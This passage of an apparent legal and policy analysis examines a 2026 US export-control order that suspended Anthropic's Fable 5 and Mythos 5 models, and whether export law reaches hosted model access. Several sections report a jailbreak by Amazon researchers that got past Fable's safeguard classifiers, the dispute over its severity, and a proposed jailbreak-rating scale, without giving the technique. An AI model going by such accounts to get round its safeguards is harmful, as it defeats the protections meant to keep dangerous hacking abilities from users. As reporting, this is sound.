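On day 130, Northlake retrains the model slightly, and it becomes better at writing attacks. The order does not specify whether the new version needs another review. De Mooy warns that cheap adjustments after the main training can change a model's capabilities.

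### Contesting a classified label

Suppose Northlake had believed on day 26 that the answer was wrong. The NSA might have tested the model with its safeguards switched off, or given it tools that customers would never have. Such errors are common in AI testing, and a developer's engineers are often the best people to spot them. But Northlake's engineers would not be allowed to see the test, and they could apply for security clearances only if the government sponsored them. Wilson Sonsini concluded that developers would have "limited ability" to challenge a determination because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

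Northlake would have little more success in court. The order creates no enforceable rights, and the label alone does not oblige Northlake to do anything, so a judge might well find that there is no final decision to review. Northlake would have a stronger case if an agency later relied on the label to restrict sales. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farm projects on security grounds. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. That ruling would be of limited use to Northlake if the whole benchmark is classified.

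De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation of each decision, with only narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to a different authority. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final say. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. They could catch a badly designed test without making it public, though more people would see it and the review would take time. Northlake would still not see the evidence, but someone other than the NSA would have checked it.

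## The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 closing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until August to design the voluntary review, so they had no procedure ready when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

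A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given US officials the launch date several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Anthropic, the US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Officials were more worried about who was using Mythos. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction of the affair for Fortune, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. If the two groups together were the new partners it announced on 2 June, officials had approved about two-thirds of them. The *Washington Post* reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the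 administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is one of its customers. In the week of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called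 senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Accounts of Friday morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. Anthropic left them up. President Trump approved the restriction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

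Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to make either model available to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Foreign nationals were people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own employees in the US on work visas.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Serving only American companies would not have worked either, since many of them employ foreigners. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

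### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day (summarised in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards. Sacks did not name the partner, but press reports identified it as Amazon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" turned to export controls. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

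Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said in its statement of 12 June that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps.

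On 30 June, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had in one case also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company had by then given the same task to eight other models, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped the Defense Department set up its bug bounty programme, read Amazon's findings. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them, because the model had done ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute and concluded that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised asking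 the government to lift the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic brought Moussouris in, gave her the report, and ran the comparison with other models itself. The administration dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical point. Anthropic has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak exposed, since officials have not publicly identified anything Fable did that weaker models could not.

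Officials could still have been right to worry. Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. If Amazon found a small gap within days, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might find a larger one. Anthropic itself expects someone eventually to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. But that risk already existed on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead, and no repair could have removed it. If Anthropic's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, the government also left no time for a repair. Anthropic needed until the end of June to build, test and agree a fix.

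The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter fits the suspicion about China better than it fits the jailbreak. He wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he may have chosen those words simply to match the export rule he was using.

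Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong and the remaining risk still too high, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing its assessment.

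### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

Many people linked the order to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, though Sacks wrote that anyone who did so was wrong. Sacks had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Rozenshtein noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as fresh proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said in a statement carried by CyberScoop that the administration had made no secret of its hostility to the company and had often weakened other export controls. Jassy had warned Bessent about all frontier models, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable abilities.

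An administration official explained the difference to Axios by saying that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model partly supports this. The warning also came from a company that had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and so had little reason to help a vendetta. Officials had earlier approved most of the wider Mythos list and raised no objection to the launch date. Two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though the request, unlike the order, was not backed by criminal penalties.

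Most likely the alarm was genuine, and officials who distrusted Anthropic gave it less time and less benefit of the doubt than they would have given another developer. Retaliation alone does not explain why they let Fable launch or allowed it back within three weeks, and the technical case does not explain the 90-minute deadline or the restriction on allies. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a similar account, complaining of a "lack of seriousness" and saying the order would never have happened had Anthropic moved to fix or pause the model.

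On 18 June members of Congress asked Commerce what "principled distinctions" it drew among advanced models, in a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). With a published test, the government could have answered by showing that Fable failed and GPT-5.5 passed. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market listing cites the risk of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. The warning is weak evidence of past bias, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

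### The partial reopening and the end of the controls

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press reports, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

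Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in "Annex A", to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. A listed organisation could therefore lose access again without having done anything wrong.

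The government first brought back Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed closed. That makes sense if the aim was to control who used the model, because Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of known organisations, whereas it sold Fable 5 to anyone. Oddly, Anthropic's foreign staff could now use the more dangerous version but not the safer one.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

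### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Fable sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The change mainly inconveniences programmers, because the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

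- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
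- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing with CAISI. The new ones matter most for later models. In the 30 June letter, which NBC News saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed on protocols and standards for releasing "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Daily Tech News Show's *Restrictions Lifted for Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's public list of commitments does not give the government a veto over releases. But Anthropic made them while two of its products were off the market, so they were only loosely voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order.

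Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs once the jailbreak is available, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. An agreed scale would not have prevented the June argument, but it would have forced each side to say which of these points it disputed.

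### Who lost access, and for how long

| Group | Model | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's direct customers worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July, after about 19 days |
| US organisations in the annex | Mythos 5 | From 26 June, after two weeks |
| Other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad | Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Fable 5 | After the controls ended on 30 June |

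Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there, and Anthropic gave no date. By 30 June no Glasswing partner needed a licence, yet Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for the remaining partners. Officials apparently kept some say over which partners got access after dropping the licence requirement. On 1 July Anthropic announced that access to both models was back, but did not mention these partners separately.

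The order also affected the US government. Some NSA analysts were told they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. An official told the *Economist*'s defence editor that those losing access included the agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to find weaknesses. Officials had worried in April that more Mythos customers would slow the service for the government, but in June the government cut off part of its own service, possibly on the NSA's advice.

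The order did not exempt allied governments. It further strained relations with them, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview, so Glasswing partners abroad could presumably keep using it, but they now knew that Washington could cut them off within hours. Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026) described allies that had relied on American AI and now saw an urgent need for their own. Developing it will take most of them years. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might move to domestic models but Europe had no real alternative. When the controls ended, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and damaging to international work on AI safety.

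Few businesses have described publicly how they coped. Fable had been on sale for little more than three days, so most had not had time to build much on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. At least one customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, was affected enough to sue. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed their own checks on the nationality of employees who use AI. An American business might then have to restrict access to a chatbot by nationality, much as defence contractors do with technical drawings. A shutdown a year after launch, when hospitals and banks had built the model into daily work, would do far more damage. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)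 reported that Anthropic had warned investors that similar restrictions could return and harm its relations with customers.

### What the government published, and when

Customers first learned of the order from Anthropic and the press. Axios broke the news of the letter on 12 June. The next day Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI chief, posted the fullest account of the government's reasons, but he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Until then, lawyers had to guess which statute Lutnick was using, and some early analyses rest on those guesses.

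Journalists also revealed the next two letters. Semafor was first to report the one of 26 June, and Bloomberg and NBC News described the one of 30 June. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Kessler gave an official explanation in testimony in July, five weeks after the shutdown.

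Commerce does not normally publish "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often uses them to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Secrecy is reasonable in those cases, because publication could alert a suspect buyer. It is harder to defend for an order against all foreign nationals. The letter described no jailbreak and named no suspect, so Commerce could have published it on 12 June without helping an attacker. Kessler also told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require them to. By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments can each review ordinary export licence applications.

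## Whether export law covers access to a hosted model

Lutnick's letter required a licence for "exports" of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's customers only had hosted access to them. If hosted use is not an export, the letter had no lawful effect on most of the people who lost access.

### How export controls work

Congress authorised the controls at issue in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover dual-use items, such as machine tools or encryption software, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. An item can be a physical product, software or technology. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use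 of an item". An engineer who emails a chip design to a colleague abroad has therefore exported technology.

BIS carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that deals with foreigners has to ask itself four questions:

1. Is the product an item under the regulations? Almost everything in the United States or of American origin is, but published information is not.
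2. Does any rule require a licence for it? BIS keeps a list of controlled items. An item that is not on the list may still need a licence because of who will use it, or because BIS has told the company so.
3. Is the company about to export the item, or do something that the law treats as an export?
4. If so, will BIS grant a licence? Congress wanted most decisions within 30 days, and BIS must give its reasons for a refusal.

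Congress directed Commerce to have a process for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence. Commerce does this with an "is informed" letter, and the requirement applies at once. But the letter cannot make something an export if the law does not already treat it as one.

Companies rarely test the limits of such a letter. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For each violation, Commerce can also impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every prompt counted as a separate export, a company running a popular chatbot could commit thousands of violations in a minute.

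Under the deemed-export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a Texas company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has exported them to Canada. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain "protected individuals".

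Two hypothetical Canadian developers show what these rules mean for Fable. Marie works in Toronto, and Daniel works in California on a temporary visa. Each asks Fable 5, which runs on a server in the United States, to look for flaws in a payments program.

### The rule on military intelligence

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. One is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, part of the controls on foreign military intelligence that BIS introduced in January 2021 in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*.

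BIS's current *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. It concerns the intelligence branches of these countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a user. Paragraph (b) was convenient for Commerce in June because it applies to any item under the regulations, even if the item is not on the control list.

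Canada is not one of the countries the rule covers. The government's best answer is that the rule also covers "diversion". A Russian officer could open an account in the name of a Toronto company or buy a real customer's password, so Commerce may sometimes need to control exports to friendly countries too. That would justify requiring a licence for customers who look suspicious. It is much harder to describe access by every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign engineers and the British government, as a set of "specific exports".

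Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide licence requirement. BIS also reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption is sensible for the GRU, but it would also have applied to Marie's employer.

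### The power over emerging technology

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), fits a worldwide order better. Congress required Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce must at least require licences for exports to embargoed countries. It can go further, but it must consider who is likely to use the technology and for what. Congress gave an individual letter as an example of an "interim" control.

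However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets out a process, led by the President with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and the process must include a public comment period. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process, although they cited the wrong paragraph for it.

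Lutnick wrote three days after the launch, so there cannot have been a comment period on these two models in particular. Commerce would have to show that it had earlier identified a wider category that included them. S&P Global reported Kessler's testimony that the rules required no review by other departments. That testimony does not help Commerce, because § 4817 has its own interagency requirement.

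Interim controls are more naturally read as applying after officials identify a technology and before they write detailed regulations for it. Commerce could reply that an interim control is pointless if officials must finish a long process before using it, an argument that has some force when a threat is urgent.

Commerce can use § 744.22 without first identifying a technology, but the rule applies only to a short list of countries. Section 4817 has no such list, but it requires the technology to be identified first. Citing both in one letter does not remove either limit, because a court would still look for a single power that covered the whole order.

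Congress also told agencies to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy. It recognised that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 suggests that foreign availability was a problem in June.

Commerce may have a better option for future models. BIS's control list has a temporary category for items it has not yet fully classified, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish an entry there describing the technical features that concern the government. Every developer would then know the threshold, and Commerce could no longer apply it to only one of them. But the entry would control only exports, so it would not settle whether prompting a hosted model counts as an export.

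### Control of the weights

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to it.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because whoever has them has the model. The Biden administration had already put some model weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025. According to Just Security, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce could not simply rely on the rule's control-list entry for weights in June 2026.

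A control on weights would not affect Marie or Daniel, because the weights stay on the server when Marie sends her prompt and Daniel never sees them. It would affect a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights directly, and it would stop Anthropic from sending a usable copy to a data centre in Toronto. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might also keep some researchers away from the model the government wanted them to fix.

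Lutnick's letter went further than the Biden rule. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

### Control of dangerous answers

When Fable replies to Marie, information leaves the United States. Rozenshtein suggested that an answer might itself count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.

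Suppose Fable finds a flaw in the payments program and writes code to exploit it. Anthropic has then sent attack code to Canada by answering Marie, and released source code to a Canadian by answering Daniel. If the regulations require a licence to export that code to Canada, each answer requires one. A soup recipe would not, because the regulations don't cover information that does not count as technology.

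This theory avoids the question of whether a user receives the model, since the user does receive the answer. But it justifies controlling some answers, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled two models by name. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not single out any kind of answer, or any controlled item that the models might help someone build. The essay adds that answers that do not exist yet are at most something a user could potentially obtain.

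Commerce could defend the wider ban as a precaution. It could argue that nobody knows in advance which prompt will produce a working attack, so if the filters let some attacks through, the only safe course is to block every answer. The legal case would then depend on how well the filters work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about. The case for a total ban would have weakened by the end of June, when Anthropic had its new classifier.

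### Control of any access

The letter's terms do not clearly support the broadest reading, that any use of the model by a foreigner is an export. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered taking the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. An engineer would not naturally describe sending the model a prompt in any of these ways.

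But Commerce evidently meant to include prompts. In the second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick exempted the listed organisations' foreign employees, who used Mythos 5 over the internet. They needed an exemption only if this use counted as a deemed export.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law, aimed at the "mere usage" of a model. If Commerce is right, Anthropic needed a licence to answer any question from either developer, even a harmless one. Commerce's position depends on whether the regulations treat a prompt and its answer as a transfer of the model.

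### Whether a prompt releases the model

For people inside the United States, the important term is "release". BIS defines it as either a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. A foreign person who asks a hosted model about his payments program gets an answer about the program, but he doesn't learn the model's weights, source code or design.

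The Harvard Law Review essay supports this reading by citing BIS's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS explained there that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology. "Potential access" is not a release either, because it does not reveal anything.

BIS has treated cloud computing similarly, taking the position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on them widely. They are not a complete defence, because the regulations do not allow anyone to rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the rules, and an agency can change its position. But Commerce would have to explain why a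 reading it had left in place for 17 years was wrong.

The essay's other argument relies on the difference between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, which computers run. BIS expressly left object code out of the deemed-export rule. A company in California can give Daniel a copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export, even though he can take it home and study it. It would be strange to treat the company more strictly for letting him send questions to a program on someone else's server.

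This comparison helps Daniel more than Marie. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so a company that emails object code to Toronto has exported it. Marie has to rely on the simpler point that Anthropic sends her an answer and keeps the model.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and because it is safer to stop a possible export first and argue about the technical details afterwards. The point about intangible technology is correct, but it does not establish that access to a hosted model is an export. When an engineer emails a design, the recipient gets the design itself, whereas Marie gets a list of bugs from the model and not the model itself.

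Commerce might have a stronger argument under a December 2024 rule on software keys, the codes that let customers use a program. If a company needs a licence to export the program, it also needs one to export the key. Developers often issue a similar code to customers who connect their own software to a model, so sending one to Marie could arguably require the same licence as sending her Fable. That is a reasonable reading of the rule's wording, but the rule seems to have been written for customers who get a copy of the program and need the key to unlock it. It is also harder to apply to Daniel, because his key never leaves the country.

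The Treasury restricts some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia, but it does so under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce probably cannot borrow the Treasury's approach, because the 2018 Act covers exports, a term Congress defined.

### The argument from distillation

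The government would likely reply that a user can get a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. If a rival trained on enough answers can do much of what the original does, Commerce could argue that providing access gradually transfers the technology.

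The Harvard Law Review essay again relies on the object code rule, arguing that the mere possibility of distilling Fable should not count as a release of Fable. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though it is slow and difficult. BIS knew this and still did not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code.

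The distillation argument also doesn't fit the cases of Marie and Daniel, who each sent one prompt, because nobody can distil a model from one answer. The argument might support a licence for customers who send millions of prompts in a suspicious pattern, or a rule that developers must detect and stop them. It doesn't justify cutting off a Canadian who wanted help with a payments program. The risk of distillation gives Congress a good reason to consider a new power over access, but it is weak support for reading that power into the present definition of release.

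### Published information and informational materials

Even if access is an export, some kinds of information are exempt.

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes from the controls software and technology that have been made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. One of BIS's examples is a subscription that anyone can buy. The Harvard Law Review essay considered this exclusion a plausible argument for Anthropic, since Fable was on general sale. The argument could not apply to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

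The exemption poses a problem for both sides. Anthropic sold the public access to Fable's answers but kept the weights secret, so subscribers had no copy of the model to pass on. If users do not receive the model when they use it, selling access does not publish it. But if Commerce insists that every user does receive the model, it has to explain why Anthropic had not already released Fable to the whole world on 9 June.

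A separate exemption protects "informational materials". The 1977 Act bars the President from using emergency powers to stop exports of items such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. Under the 2018 Act, Commerce may not use its export powers, including its power over emerging technology, on material that this exemption protects (U.S. Code sections 4813(b) and 4817(b)(4)). This contradicts the Harvard Law Review essay, which describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, raised the exemption in its complaint.

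The exemption's scope is uncertain. As it appears in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, it does not cover materials "otherwise controlled for export" under certain sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, so lawyers can argue over whether this limit still has any effect. Courts will also be reluctant to read "information" broadly, because the 2018 Act defines technology as a kind of information. If all information were exempt, Commerce could not control a chip design sent by email.

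Fable's written answers look fairly similar to the publications and news feeds that Congress listed, but a running model looks much less like them. Marie would therefore have a decent argument that the government could not stop Anthropic from sending her an ordinary report on her program. Her argument would be weaker if the reply were a working attack.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's text and the debate are in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsor, Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

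The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows it still in the Senate Banking Committee in August, the latest stage listed. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*).

The bill's supporters were mainly thinking of chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill's definition of remote access is broader than that. It would cover a foreign person's use of any item under US jurisdiction over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. One supporter told the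 House that this meant people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text does not list any countries.

The bill would therefore cover both Marie, who uses a server in another country, and Daniel, a foreign person who remotely uses a server in the United States. Commerce could send Anthropic an "is informed" letter about remote access without having to call a prompt an export. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but the committees could not block them. The protection for informational materials would still apply.

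Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. The bill is good evidence of what many legislators believed in January 2026, but it does not prove what Congress meant in 2018. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and one supporter, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, said only that existing laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. The bill is stronger evidence when combined with BIS's advisory opinions, because the agency had given companies the same reading of the law since 2009.

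## What customers and developers could do about the June order

Eleven days after the shutdown, Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, asked a federal court to strike down the June order. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes software for litigators. A lawyer uploads the documents in a case, and the software drafts pleadings and motions that are ready to file, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Legion said it relied on Fable 5 both to build and to run the software.

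### Legion's complaint

Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and named Commerce Secretary Lutnick among the defendants, but Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI moves too fast for a company to win back ground lost during a suspension. A court grants a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while the case is pending, only to prevent harm that a later judgment could not repair. Legion's claim of such harm was open to doubt, since it had used Fable for three days at most and could fall back on older models.

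MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion accused the government of exceeding:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond its powers. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint said that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.
- The second was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the source of the protection for informational materials.
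- The third was the APA. Legion's point that every frontier model can review code for flaws fits best here, since it suggests that officials had no good reason to single out Anthropic's models.

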